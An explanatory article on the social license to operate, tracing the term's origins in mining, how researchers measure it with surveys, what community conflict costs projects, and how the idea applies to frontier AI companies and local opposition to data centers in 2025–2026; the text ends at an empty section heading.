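# Social license to operate and the legitimacy of frontier AI development

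## What is a social license to operate?

A social license to operate is the continuing acceptance or approval of a project or company by the people it affects, beyond what the law requires. The phrase, often shortened to "social license", became popular in mining in the 2000s and has since spread to fish farming, tourism, paper milling and banking. More recently, writers have applied it to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

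Suppose a company has every permit it needs for a copper mine, has paid its fees, and holds a title to the ore that any court would uphold. On the morning the trucks are due, two hundred villagers sit down across the only access road, and they come back the next two days. The company has broken no law, but it cannot mine because it lacks a social license.

*Earning a Social Licence to Operate* (Joyce and Thomson, 2000), a study of mining conflicts in Latin America, gave an early definition that later writers still cite. A project has a social license, they wrote, when it has "the broad acceptance of society to conduct its activities". They insisted that the license can come only from the project's neighbors, not from a civil authority, a political structure, the legal system or the company's audit of itself.

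Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023) reviewed the academic literature in *Conceptualising social licence to operate* and found no agreement on what the term means. Some scholars define it as meeting society's expectations, and others as a process of continual engagement. Another version is based on the right of Indigenous peoples and other affected groups to give or withhold free, prior and informed consent, meaning agreement without pressure, in advance and with full information. Stuart and colleagues settled on a broad definition from 2011, the level of approval that a project gets from its stakeholders. This can range from grudging tolerance of the project to trust in the company behind it.

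### Where the phrase came from

The usual account credits the phrase "social license to operate" to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, who used it at a World Bank meeting in March 1997. The Canadian Mining Hall of Fame still says that he introduced it. According to Breakey (2023) in *The Social Licence to Operate*, Cooney had noticed that local communities, sometimes with help from international campaign groups, could now disrupt a mine or make it very expensive to run, so obeying the law and keeping the central government happy was no longer enough. A rival account credits Henson Moore, who used the phrase in an American paper-industry magazine in October 1996.

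Both accounts are wrong, as Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, shows from dated sources. Moore told him in 2018 that he had not invented the term and could not remember where it came from. In newspaper and book archives Vanclay then found people using it earlier, and in quite different trades. Florence Hamrick used it of colleges in a doctoral thesis that she defended in November 1995. A Shell director, John Colligan, warned an oil and gas audience in June 1996 that companies could lose theirs. That August Don Argus, who ran the National Australia Bank, said that Australian banks had only a tenuous hold on it. All three used the phrase in passing, as if it were already common, and none gave any sign of having invented it. (It was not familiar everywhere. In the late 1990s managers at the forestry company MacMillan Bloedel went looking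 for a definition, found none, and made up their own: "meeting social expectations beyond the law".)

Vanclay traces the idea further back, to the Royal Society of Arts' 1993–1995 inquiry into the future of British business. Its final report used "licence to operate" fourteen times, always without "social", to mean public confidence that a company's operations are legitimate. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, told Vanclay that he had heard the idea in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who said it was widely used in the extractive industries. The idea was also present in the chemical industry, where by 1993 ICI's community team in the north of England listed protecting the firm's "licence to operate" among its aims.

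The evidence that Cooney and Moore did not coin the term is very strong, because it appeared in print before they used it. The evidence linking the term to the inquiry is weaker. It consists of a similarity in meaning, a magazine columnist's 1996 attribution of the longer phrase to the inquiry, and Goyder's memory of a conversation more than thirty years earlier. Vanclay himself concludes that nobody may ever know who coined the term.

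Mining companies had particular reasons to adopt the idea of a social license. During the 1990s the industry had a series of chemical spills, failures of dams holding mine waste, and conflicts with communities near its sites. In a 1996 Roper poll, mining ranked last in popularity among 24 American industries, behind tobacco.

Joyce and Thomson describe how opposition to mining grew in Latin America even though governments there had just rewritten their mining and environmental laws to resemble those of rich countries. Companies had assumed that the risks were now defined and manageable. Part of the reason for the opposition is that a mine has to go where the ore is, whoever lives there. In most of the region, the state also owns what lies underground and grants the right to mine it, while other people own the surface. Those people bore the damage while the wealth went elsewhere. Many of them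 also doubted that their government would enforce its own environmental code, so its permits did little to reassure them. The return of democracy had made it easier for them to speak out, and the internet had helped them find allies abroad. Joyce and Thomson stress that many of these communities wanted a share of the benefits and some control over what happened to them, and had no objection to mining as such.

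### Legal, social and political licenses

A legal license is permission that a public authority grants under law. *A social license for nuclear technologies* (2020) explains that the authority follows a set procedure and usually records the result in a written permit. The permit lists the conditions and often an end date. To withdraw it, the authority normally has to give reasons, and the company can appeal.

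The legal scholar Nigel Bankes says that a social license comes from society, or some part of it, rather than from a regulator, which leaves open which part. Its terms are people's expectations, which are mostly unwritten, can change, and differ between groups. Stuart and colleagues note that many scholars dislike the word "license" for this reason, because it suggests a single document that one community hands over and that a company either has or lacks. A social license also has no fixed term. The company has to keep earning it, and can lose it after one spill or broken promise, without notice or any way to appeal.

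It is also harder to tell whether a company has a social license. Vanclay calls the license a metaphor, thinks nobody should try to measure it, and warns that a lack of protest does not show that people have granted it. People who stay quiet may be content, but they may also be afraid, unaware of the project, or sure that complaining is useless. He holds that obvious protest does show that the license is missing. His warning about silence is sound, but the claim about protest seems too strong where a few dozen people protest and thousands of their neighbors are happy with the project.

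If a social license matters to a company only because angry neighbors can stop work, then neighbors who are too poor or too divided to do so cannot withdraw it. Stuart and colleagues therefore distinguish people's judgments of a project from the effect of those judgments on it, since a mine can keep operating even when a community rejects it outright.

Some authors add a political license, which is the approval of the government in power. Stuart and colleagues describe it as resting on what a project contributes to the state's development plans. A project can have a political license without a legal one, or the reverse. A president may want a mine for its export earnings while the water agency refuses the permit, or a new government may turn against an industry that has all its permits. Business writers tend to add an economic license instead, meaning the support of investors.

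### Descriptive and normative legitimacy

"Legitimate" has two senses, and arguments about social license go wrong when they switch between them. An actor has descriptive legitimacy if people believe its power or activity is rightful, which a good survey can establish. It has normative legitimacy if it has the right to do what it does, whatever people believe, so no survey can settle whether it does.

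Suppose a mine has brought jobs to a town, and nine in ten residents say the company has every right to be there. The company has also hidden test results showing that arsenic is seeping into the town's wells. The mine has a great deal of descriptive legitimacy, but hardly anyone who knew about the arsenic would say the company had the right to carry on. In another town, residents block construction of a water-treatment plant because of a false rumor that it will poison them. It may be entirely right to build the plant even though it has no descriptive legitimacy there.

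On most definitions, a social license describes how people actually view a project. They form that view from sources such as their own experience, gossip, news coverage and technical reports, and Stuart and colleagues point out that some of this information is wrong or slanted. But the word "license" suggests permission, and so a right. Breakey traces how use of the term has changed. Cooney used it to describe a fact that a prudent company had to plan for. In the decades since, people have come to treat the social license as something close to a moral requirement, which an industry ought to meet before it operates in a place.

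The philosopher Tim Dare, whose argument Breakey summarizes, grants that community acceptance counts for something but denies that it can settle whether anyone ought to approve of a practice. Communities can be fickle, badly informed or selfish, and a loud minority can sway them. Critics usually raise these points against communities that say no, but the points apply equally to those that say yes, as the town with the arsenic shows.

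However, regulators can fall under the influence of the companies they oversee, and lawsuits favor those who can afford them. When this happens, withdrawing acceptance may be the only way people have left to raise a justified complaint, and Breakey argues that an elected government then owes them at least a serious look at the industry. Public acceptance therefore has real moral weight, but it is not decisive. It justifies what a company does only if the people who accepted it knew what they were accepting, could have refused, and were the right people to ask.

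### How the idea reached AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A model that is at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Few companies can afford to stay at the frontier. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has urged the US Congress to aim safety rules at "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems".

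Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Such harm might occur because an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or because people use a capable system to do harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that many people who go into AI policy literally fear such outcomes. The worst case he describes in *Import AI 410* is that humans gradually lose all power over their future and perhaps die out. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is.

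If the risk is real, frontier AI development resembles the disputes over mines. A private company makes the decision and takes much of the gain, while people who had no part in the decision carry much of the risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions (Fortune, 2025). When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." According to CBS News, he also called the development of AI "an experiment" and described Anthropic as an attempt to put guardrails on it. A month earlier, the signatories of an open letter had accused technology companies of pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, without broad public consent (Fortune, 2025).

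The first writers to apply the term to AI were concerned with smaller dangers. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) discussed a proposal that financial technology firms should seek a social license for processing their customers' data, and criticized its proponents for never explaining how to get one. The same year, François Candelon and two colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group published *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a ‘Social License’* in MIT Sloan Management Review. It opened with the case of Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from billions of online images without asking the people in them. Deloitte's *AI and ethics* drew the comparison with extraction at more length, comparing AI tools for courts and benefit offices with gas companies in New South Wales that had legal permission to explore but not the acceptance of local people.

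The same three consultants, Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills (2022), brought the idea to a wider business audience in *Society won't trust A.I. until business earns that trust*. They credited the idea to mining and defined a social license for AI as a shared perception that a company has secured the right to use the technology for particular purposes. They insisted that companies cannot award themselves this license. Their main example was the phone apps that governments hoped would trace contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. The apps worked, but they failed in the United States because people did not trust companies and governments with their data. A longer version of the argument, BCG Henderson Institute's *Why AI Needs a Social License* (2022), mentioned extinction as a fear, familiar from films, that helped to explain why the public was wary.

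People who distrusted a tracing app could choose not to install it, but a catastrophe caused by frontier AI would also reach people who had never used an AI product. The older business argument therefore does not fully apply to frontier AI. Later writers have come closer to addressing this problem. Breakey's 2023 collection includes a paper by Umair Ghori and Tarisa Yasin on using social license to regulate autonomous weapons. At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella warned that AI developers could lose the "social permission" to spend energy on AI unless it did something useful, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers*.

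In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) applies the term directly to frontier AI companies. His main concern is that a small number of private actors write the documents that set their models' values, with no formal democratic oversight. He considers these companies' social license "already under strain" and cites, without giving figures, growing opposition to data centers and widespread doubt that most people will share in the gains from AI.

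## How is a social license measured?

Researchers usually measure a social license by surveying people affected by a project on how much they agree with statements about the company. The best-known statements are based on a pyramid model that Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants to mining companies, published in 2011. Researchers at Australia's national science agency (CSIRO) developed a second method, which is used to identify why people accept a mine.

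### The pyramid

The pyramid has four levels. At the bottom, people withhold or withdraw the license. Above that come acceptance, approval and, at the top, psychological identification. A company has to cross a threshold of legitimacy to reach acceptance, of credibility to reach approval, and of trust to reach psychological identification.

People who withhold or withdraw a license act against the project by blocking roads, suing, organizing boycotts or sabotaging equipment. They move up to acceptance once they think the company is legitimate, meaning that it follows the rules. (This is legitimacy in the descriptive sense.) The rules include local customs as well as laws, so a company with a valid permit to drill beside a burial ground might still not be seen as legitimate. At the acceptance level, people tolerate the project but watch it closely, and old complaints tend to come back.

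Credibility means that people believe what the company tells them. To get it, a company usually has to negotiate a formal agreement about who will do what, and then keep its side. People who find the company credible may move from acceptance to approval, which means they see the mine as a good neighbor and are pleased with what they and the company have done together.

Trust is a willingness to risk harm from another's actions because one expects them to act well. If a farmer believes a mine's water tests because a university laboratory checks them, she finds the company credible. If she also agrees to a waste dam uphill from her house, she trusts the company. The level above this threshold is psychological identification, where people feel that the mine is partly theirs, help run joint projects, and side with the company against its critics.

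The levels are ordered from most to least dangerous for the company. A higher level is not necessarily better for the company's neighbors, because people who identify with a mine may stop checking its water.

### From pyramid to questionnaire

*Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate* describes how Boutilier and Thomson turned the pyramid into a survey at San Cristóbal, a mine in the Bolivian highlands. After tracing how acceptance of the mine rose and fell over fifteen years, they asked representatives of local groups to rate about two dozen statements on a 5-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The total score matched what the representatives said aloud about supporting or opposing the mine.

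In the pyramid model, anyone who has reached a high level should also have passed those below it. Someone who trusts a mine, for example, should also accept that it has a right to be there. At San Cristóbal, the separate scores for each level departed from this pattern often enough that Boutilier and Thomson reworked the statements.

They spent three years doing so, with studies in Australia, Bolivia and Mexico, and then took a list of fifteen back to the original mine. This time they ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. It produced four groups, or factors, which did stack. All fifteen statements appear in the appendices to *Community values for environmental assets in Cockburn Sound* (2024), a study for the Western Australian Marine Science Institution (WAMSI) that adapted them to a planned port:

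- Economic legitimacy has two statements, including "We can gain from a relationship with the mine".
- Socio-political legitimacy has four, including "The mine treats everyone fairly".
- Interactional trust has four, including "The mine listens to us".
- Institutionalized trust has five, including "The mine shares decision-making with us".

These factors changed the pyramid. Economic legitimacy became the base, where people tend to accept a project if they see enough benefit for themselves. Socio-political legitimacy and interactional trust share the next level, and people tend not to approve of a project if they find both missing. Institutionalized trust, the belief that the company and the community have a lasting regard for each other's interests, is at the top and leads to psychological identification.

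*A Measure of the Social License to Operate* (Boutilier, 2017) later cut the list to twelve statements. Boutilier had dropped statements over several years, in several countries, until the remaining ones formed a single consistent set. This set is good for producing one overall score, but it no longer separates four kinds of judgment.

The statements may support little more than a single score, because other researchers have not found the four factors again. Richert and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring the extent of a Social License to Operate*, applied the scale to the oil and gas industry in Western Australia and found two. Burton, Pauli and colleagues (2024), who carried out the Cockburn Sound study, also found two among 1,340 residents of Perth. One covered economic benefit and the other covered everything to do with how the developer treats people. The second factor was borderline. Their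 rule was to keep a factor only if its eigenvalue, which reflects how much of the variation in people's answers it accounts for, was above 1. The eigenvalues were 8.39 and 0.97, so the rule, applied strictly, leaves one factor.

*Social licence in natural resource dependent industries* (Dumbrell, 2022) reports a trial of the scale on farmers and other landholders in southeastern Australia with a high-pressure gas pipeline running through their properties. The answers did not fit the four-level model when it was first tested directly, though with only 126 respondents the test was weak. A looser analysis again gave two factors.

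The pipeline results also reversed the order the pyramid predicts. If economic legitimacy is the easiest level to reach, people should score a company higher on it than on any level above it. The Perth residents did, by 3.28 to 2.95 on the 5-point scale, but the landholders gave the pipeline company, SEA Gas, 3.30 for economic legitimacy and 3.51 for how it dealt with them. Dumbrell attributes this to the pipeline bringing few jobs to the farms it crosses, while the company had handled its relations with the owners well. The wording may also have lowered the economic score, because the economic statements in this version said that the community "needs the cooperation" of SEA Gas, and a farmer who is happy with the compensation could easily disagree.

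The evidence therefore supports the overall score better than it supports the levels. The score can show roughly how favorably people view a company, but there is little reason to think that every company has to pass through the same levels in the same order.

### How fairness and contact lead to acceptance

The pyramid sorts people by how much they support a project. Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, studied what changes that support. They surveyed people in an Australian mining region more than once to compare answers over time. They asked about the mine's effects on local services such as housing and medical care, people's contact with company staff, and procedural fairness, meaning whether people felt heard, respected and treated impartially when decisions were made.

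They then used path analysis, which estimates a chain of relationships instead of a single one. As an invented example, suppose each extra point for fairness goes with 0.5 points more trust in the company, and each extra point of trust goes with 0.6 points more acceptance. A one-point gain in fairness then goes with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points more acceptance through trust. Path analysis can compare this indirect relationship with a direct one between fairness and acceptance.

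Moffat and Zhang found that damage to local services, the quality of people's contact with the company and the fairness of its procedures all affected acceptance through people's trust in the company. According to Kleene's summary in *On granting a social license to operate* (2020), their model also included the amount of contact, but Moffat and Zhang list only the quality of contact among the influences that mattered. The quality of a company's contact with people may therefore matter more than the amount.

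Surveying the same region over time makes this order of events more believable, but it does not prove that trust causes acceptance. Someone with a well-paid job at the mine might both trust the company and accept the mine because of the job. The model also relies on people's judgments of whether the company is trustworthy, and a friendly community officer might improve those judgments without making the mine any safer.

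People who live far from any mine have no contact to rate, so later versions of the model leave out contact. Zhang, Moffat and colleagues, in *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, studied the public in Australia, China and Chile. They examined how trust in the industry was affected by whether people thought the benefits of mining were fairly shared, whether they thought the industry dealt fairly with society, and how much confidence they had in the way their country governs mining. *National level paths to the mining industry’s Social Licence to Operate*, which Moffat co-authored, tested a path model on a 2016 survey of 1,091 Finns.

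### What an average can hide

Suppose a mining company surveys 200 people and works out the average score for each of three groups. All the numbers here are invented.

| Group | People surveyed | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | 120 | 4.1 |
| Shopkeepers and contractors | 60 | 4.4 |
| Herders | 20 | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 200 | 3.9 |

The company tells its investors that it scored 3.9 out of 5, which is close to "agree" on every statement. But the herders own the land under the only road to the mine, and a month later they close the road. Weighting the groups equally would not have helped much, since the average would still have been 3.3, above the midpoint. The company could have seen the danger only by looking at the herders' score separately and asking what they were able to do.

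Boutilier and Thomson respond to this problem in *The Social License*, their book about San Cristóbal, by combining each leader's score with a map of who is connected to whom, so that a hostile but well-connected leader stands out. This helps a company see who could cause it trouble, but it does nothing for people with a serious complaint and no connections, who would appear on such a map as a small risk.

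### How far can the scores be trusted?

A survey's result depends first on who takes it. Boutilier and Thomson questioned representatives of groups, which makes sense if leaders decide whether a road stays open, but leaders may be friendlier to the mine than their members are. Dumbrell tried to reach everyone on the pipeline's route and got usable answers from 126 of 592 landholders (21%). The average is too high if the angriest owners refused to talk to anyone connected with the company, and too low if contented owners did not bother to respond. Taylor (2025) notes that companies cannot be certain whom they should deal with to earn a license. Surveying a wider public avoids relying on leaders, but thousands of people who bear none of the harm can then outnumber the few who bear most of it.

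Companies and developers have also paid for much of the work on measuring social license. Boutilier and Thomson developed their measure while consulting at the mine. In *From Metaphor to Management Tool*, Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) offered mine managers the social license as a way to stabilize the social and political setting for business. The pipeline survey was part of SEA Gas's yearly consultation with landholders. Contractors put the statements to them in person or by telephone, and removed their names before passing the answers to Dumbrell. These landholders receive compensation from SEA Gas and need its permission for some kinds of work on their own land, so some may well have answered more favorably than they felt.

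None of this proves that the scores are wrong. The state government behind the Perth port funded the survey of residents, yet the result was lukewarm, which suggests the survey wasn't rigged to please its sponsor. But the company usually decides when to run a survey, which groups to include and whether to share the results. It can therefore mislead people by publishing only its good scores, even if every score is accurate.

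Vanclay's warning that a lack of protest does not show consent also applies to questionnaires, because people can choose the middle answer without having a view. In the Perth survey, respondents who were unsure or had no view were told to choose "neither agree nor disagree", which counts as 3. Of the 1,340 respondents, 106 gave this answer to all fifteen statements. Only 42% of all respondents had heard of the planned port, and only 20% had heard of Westport, the government body developing it. Burton and colleagues think the neutral scores probably reflect this lack of awareness.

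Very different publics can produce the same average score. If 100 people have never heard of a company and all tick the middle box, it scores 3.0. If 50 of them love it and 50 hate it, it also scores 3.0. The company has neither a license nor an opponent in the first case, but may soon face a blockade in the second. Researchers can distinguish the two by reporting the spread of answers and giving "don't know" its own box. Dumbrell offered an "unsure" option and counted those answers as 3, but repeated the factor analysis without them and got the same result.

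The Perth answers may also have measured something broader than opinions of Westport. People who thought the survey would influence decisions about the port gave higher scores on both factors, and the link was especially strong for the factor covering how Westport treats people. Burton and colleagues suggest that this belief may be a proxy for trust in institutions generally. If so, a company's score depends partly on how respondents feel about government and authority, which the company can do little to change.

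A score would be most useful if it could predict conflict, but there is little evidence that it can. Boutilier and Thomson checked their first survey against the same people's spoken support or opposition. Boutilier checked the twelve-statement version against qualitative estimates of the license, and against how useful it was for planning how to reduce a project's risks. Both checks suggest that the statements measure people's attitudes. To test prediction properly, researchers would need to score dozens of projects, wait several years and count the stoppages.

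Scores are likely to be an imperfect guide to stoppages, partly because, as Stuart and colleagues point out, a mine can keep running in a community that rejects it. In *How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?*, Dumbrell, Adamson and colleagues (2021) compared 47 published cases from 25 countries, covering mining, farming, energy and other industries that depend on natural resources. They tested ten conditions, including economic benefits, compensation and consultation, and found that none was necessary for gaining or losing a license.

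Researchers found that a combination of conditions went with keeping a license, including benefits beyond the company, adequate consultation, little media coverage and few protests. Protests are not much help for prediction, since researchers often treat them as the sign that a license is missing. The same research found that losing a license was not enough by itself to make a company change its behavior. A low score is therefore a reason to find out what is wrong, but it does not reliably predict what will happen next.

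### Which statements would work for an AI company?

A frontier AI company resembles the Perth port more than the Bolivian mine, because most of the people it may affect have never dealt with it. Burton and colleagues adapted the statements for the port by replacing "us" with the people of Western Australia, so "The mine listens to us" became a statement that Westport listens to the population's concerns. The same change would make some of the statements usable for an AI company, but not all.

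| Original statement | Use with an AI company |
|---|---|
| "We can gain from a relationship with the mine" | Works if reworded to ask about gains from the company's AI. Users can answer from experience. |
| The mine "makes a contribution to the well-being of the whole region" | Works with "country" or "world" in place of "region", though people have to guess about the future. |
| "The mine treats everyone fairly" | Works in part. Most people would have to rely on news reports and the company's reputation. |
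| "The mine listens to us" | Fails for most people, who have never tried to tell the company anything. |
| "We are very satisfied with our relation with the mine" | Fails. Users would probably rate the chatbot. |
| "The mine shares decision-making with us" | Easy to answer, but nearly everyone would have to say no. |

The statements about benefits apply best to AI companies. Those about a relationship apply worst, which is a problem because most of the fifteen statements are about how the company behaves toward respondents. Someone who uses a chatbot every day knows whether it helps with work, but has no more experience of how the company makes decisions than a driver has of an oil company's board. If that person ticks the middle box for every statement about the company, the average will look like mild acceptance when it mainly reflects a lack of contact.

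People who deal directly with AI companies, such as employees, business customers and residents beside data centers, could sensibly answer all fifteen statements. A survey could give them the full list and the general public a shorter one, as long as nobody averaged the two sets of results.

Moffat and Zhang's original model has the same weakness, since few people have had contact with AI company staff. The national version fits better because people who have never met anyone who works in AI can still say whether they think the gains from AI are fairly shared, whether the industry deals fairly with society, and whether they have confidence in the laws and regulators that oversee it. National polls on AI already cover regulation, but questions about policy don't measure whether people accept a particular company.

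Both methods would also need questions about risk, because none of the fifteen statements is about danger. A villager could agree with all of them without saying whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of the waste dam bursting was acceptable. At a mine, worries about safety might show up in answers about trust, but a survey about companies whose leaders talk about catastrophic risk would have to ask people directly how large they think the risk is and whether they would accept it.

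## What happens when a project has permits but its neighbors object?

Neighbors can often stop a lawful project by making it slow and expensive to build. They usually start with complaints and petitions, then sue or appeal the permit, and may block the road if that fails. The company must keep paying its staff and lenders while nothing gets built, so each week of delay makes the project less attractive to investors. The politicians who approved it may start to worry about the next election, and some withdraw the permit. Some companies give up before that happens.

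### What conflict costs a mining company

Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) quantified this process in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*. They examined 50 conflicts between mines and local communities, using published records and their own field experience. They also interviewed 45 people in confidence, mostly from mining, oil and gas companies, about what such conflicts cost.

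Opponents blockaded the project in 25 of the 50 cases. Someone died in 21 of them, and 15 ended with the project suspended or abandoned. The parties argued most often about pollution and access to natural resources such as water. Opponents tended to file complaints or lawsuits before they turned to physical protest, so companies often had time to respond. Projects were most vulnerable during planning and construction, before the company had sunk most of its money and begun to earn any. (Franks and colleagues picked conflicts that had dragged on or escalated, so these numbers don't show how often mines in general run into trouble.)

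Delay was the most common cost. For a mine that costs $3 billion to $5 billion to build, interviewees estimated that delay cost roughly $20 million a week in net present value, which is what a project's future earnings are worth today. Delay lowers this value even if the mine eventually sells all its ore. Suppose a mine's future profits are worth $10 billion today and investors require a 10% annual return. If the mine opens a year late, the profits are worth $10 billion ÷ 1.1, or about $9.1 billion. That is a loss of about $17 million a week, not counting the wages of idle workers.

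The interviewees' figure also agrees with one company's published accounts, in which a nine-month delay at a Latin American mine in 2010 added $750 million to its costs. Smaller losses included $750,000 a day at one operation when a conflict shut down a few power lines, and about $10,000 a day from a delay to early exploration. Conflict also uses up managers' time. Some companies reported that their senior managers spent more than 80% of their time on sites that earned a tenth of the company's income or less.

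These figures show that conflict can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, but they are weaker evidence of what it usually costs. Many came from company staff speaking anonymously, and several interviewees said such numbers help community-relations teams win support from senior management. That gives those teams a reason to remember the expensive cases.

### Votes against two mines

Tambogrande is a farming town in northern Peru, in a district known for its limes and mangoes. The Canadian company Manhattan Minerals wanted to dig an open pit there, which would have forced thousands of residents to move. In June 2002 the municipality held a vote, and about 94% of those who voted opposed mining in the district. The national government didn't treat the result as binding. The project ended in late 2003, when a state-owned mining company ruled that Manhattan had not met the financial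 conditions of its agreement. According to Franks and colleagues, the owners reported a loss of $59.3 million on the project and gave up ore valued at $253 million.

In March 2003, 81% of voters in Esquel, a town in Argentine Patagonia, rejected a gold mine planned nearby. *Conflict with communities a big cost* (2014), a University of Queensland summary of the research on mining conflicts, attributes the opposition to the mine's planned use of cyanide to separate gold from rock. The vote had no legal force, but the company stopped work. In 2006 it wrote off $379 million and gave up reserves worth a projected $1.33 billion.

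A vote is much better evidence that a community objects than a roadblock, which a few dozen people can set up whatever their neighbors think. A vote also makes it hard for a company to blame outside agitators. The votes probably hurt both projects by showing investors and officials that the opposition would last, although the formal reason for ending the Tambogrande project was financial.

In India, a court made local support a legal condition for a mine. The mining group Vedanta planned to dig bauxite, the ore of aluminum, in the state of Orissa. The national government revoked the project's environmental permits in 2010 after long protests. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the mine could go ahead only if the village councils in the area supported it, and all twelve rejected it.

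### The Canadian pipeline dispute

By the 2010s, Canadians were arguing about social license in their own country. Justin Trudeau campaigned for prime minister in 2015 on the idea that governments grant permits but only communities can grant permission. CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada* reports that Jim Cooney, the mining executive often credited with the phrase "social license", argued that energy companies face two approval processes, one for a government permit and one for the support of local communities and their allies. It adds that experts disagreed about whether the spread of the idea was good.

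Critics complained that the idea of a social license undermined lawful process. A regulator hears evidence under known rules and gives reasons for its decision, which a court can review. Opponents who lost before the regulator could then claim that the company still needed a social license, a second test with no rules or judge, which no company could prove it had passed. A long pipeline also crosses the land of many communities, and if each has a veto, one refusal can block a project that all the others want.

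The dispute over the Trans Mountain pipeline supports part of this complaint. In 2016 Canada's federal government approved an expansion of the pipeline, which carries oil from Alberta to the Pacific coast. Several First Nations, the government of British Columbia and the cities of Vancouver and Burnaby opposed it, though other First Nations along the route had signed agreements with the company. In April 2018 the owner, Kinder Morgan, stopped most spending on the expansion and blamed the uncertainty from this opposition. The federal government then bought the pipeline for C$4.5 billion. The expansion opened in May 2024. It cost about C$34 billion, only partly because of the opposition.

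The critics were right that nobody had said whose acceptance the pipeline needed, but some of the objectors were asking the government to follow its own law. In August 2018 a federal court quashed the approval, partly because the government had not properly consulted First Nations. The case also shows that a project can survive objections if its owner has the money to wait. The government could use public money to take on a risk that a private company would not.

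### How many data centers have neighbors stopped?

Companies train and run AI models in data centers, which also host much of the internet. Data centers are the part of AI development that most resembles a mine, because they need a site, permits, electricity and often water, and people live next to them.

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to data centers in the United States, valued the projects that opponents blocked or delayed in all of 2025 at $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of active opposition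 groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the following spring (Fortune (2026)).

A delayed project may still go ahead, so counts of projects that stopped altogether are more informative. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports the firm Relae's finding that community opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and used zoning bans to stop four, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the value of cancellations that year at more than $260 billion by early October.

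The trackers use different methods, so their totals cannot be added together. They also rely on announced values, and developers might never have found the money for some of the projects. Even the highest total, Heatmap's $260 billion, would be only about 9% of the value of the US projects that companies plan to build. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 of these, worth about $3 trillion and due to start construction between 2026 and 2030.

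Officials have also begun to impose moratoria, temporary bans that give them time to write rules. In early 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, says communities around the country then turned to local ballots. New York later adopted the first statewide moratorium, covering new hyperscale data centers (the largest kind), and Cleveland paused new standalone data centers. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that governments now often act before anyone has proposed a project.

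Politicians in both parties have backed stopping new data centers. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had overseen a building boom, told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to halt data center permits. Six weeks later he lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who blamed him for the speed of the boom and promised a moratorium, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

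### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They voted against data centers in 40 of them, according to *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026), written for Axios. The count comes from Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists what the measures would do.

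| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Passed |
| Ban the largest ones, or all with some exceptions | 12 | Passed |
| Impose a six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Add zoning rules, a public vote or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| State opposition, without legal force | 2 | Passed |
| State support, without legal force | 7 | Failed |
| Rezone land, allow data centers on a site or uphold terms for talks with a developer | 6 | Failed |
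| Require reviews of large developments, including data centers | 1 | Failed |

The last row is Harwood, North Dakota, the only place where the result favored developers. Nine of the 41 measures had no legal force. Twenty-one were in Ohio, including four on separate pieces of land in Wilmington. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a different tracker that lists 45 measures, with Harwood again the only exception.

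The 41 measures did not come from a random sample of American towns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of them. Citizens are most likely to collect signatures where people are already angry, so a vote in every American town would probably have been less lopsided.

Still, polls suggest that developers would have lost most of those votes too. In NBC News's exit poll, which Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center where they live. A Gallup survey earlier in the year, cited in McDowell News' *Data center politics*, found that about 71% of American adults opposed one in their area. Opposition may have grown quickly, since in a September 2025 poll 44% said they would welcome a data center nearby (Fortune (2025)), but the questions differed,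 so the size of the change is uncertain.

In Piqua, an Ohio city of about 20,000 people where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters banned data centers and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. Other local politicians can see that they may lose their jobs if they approve a lawful project.

### A data center that went ahead

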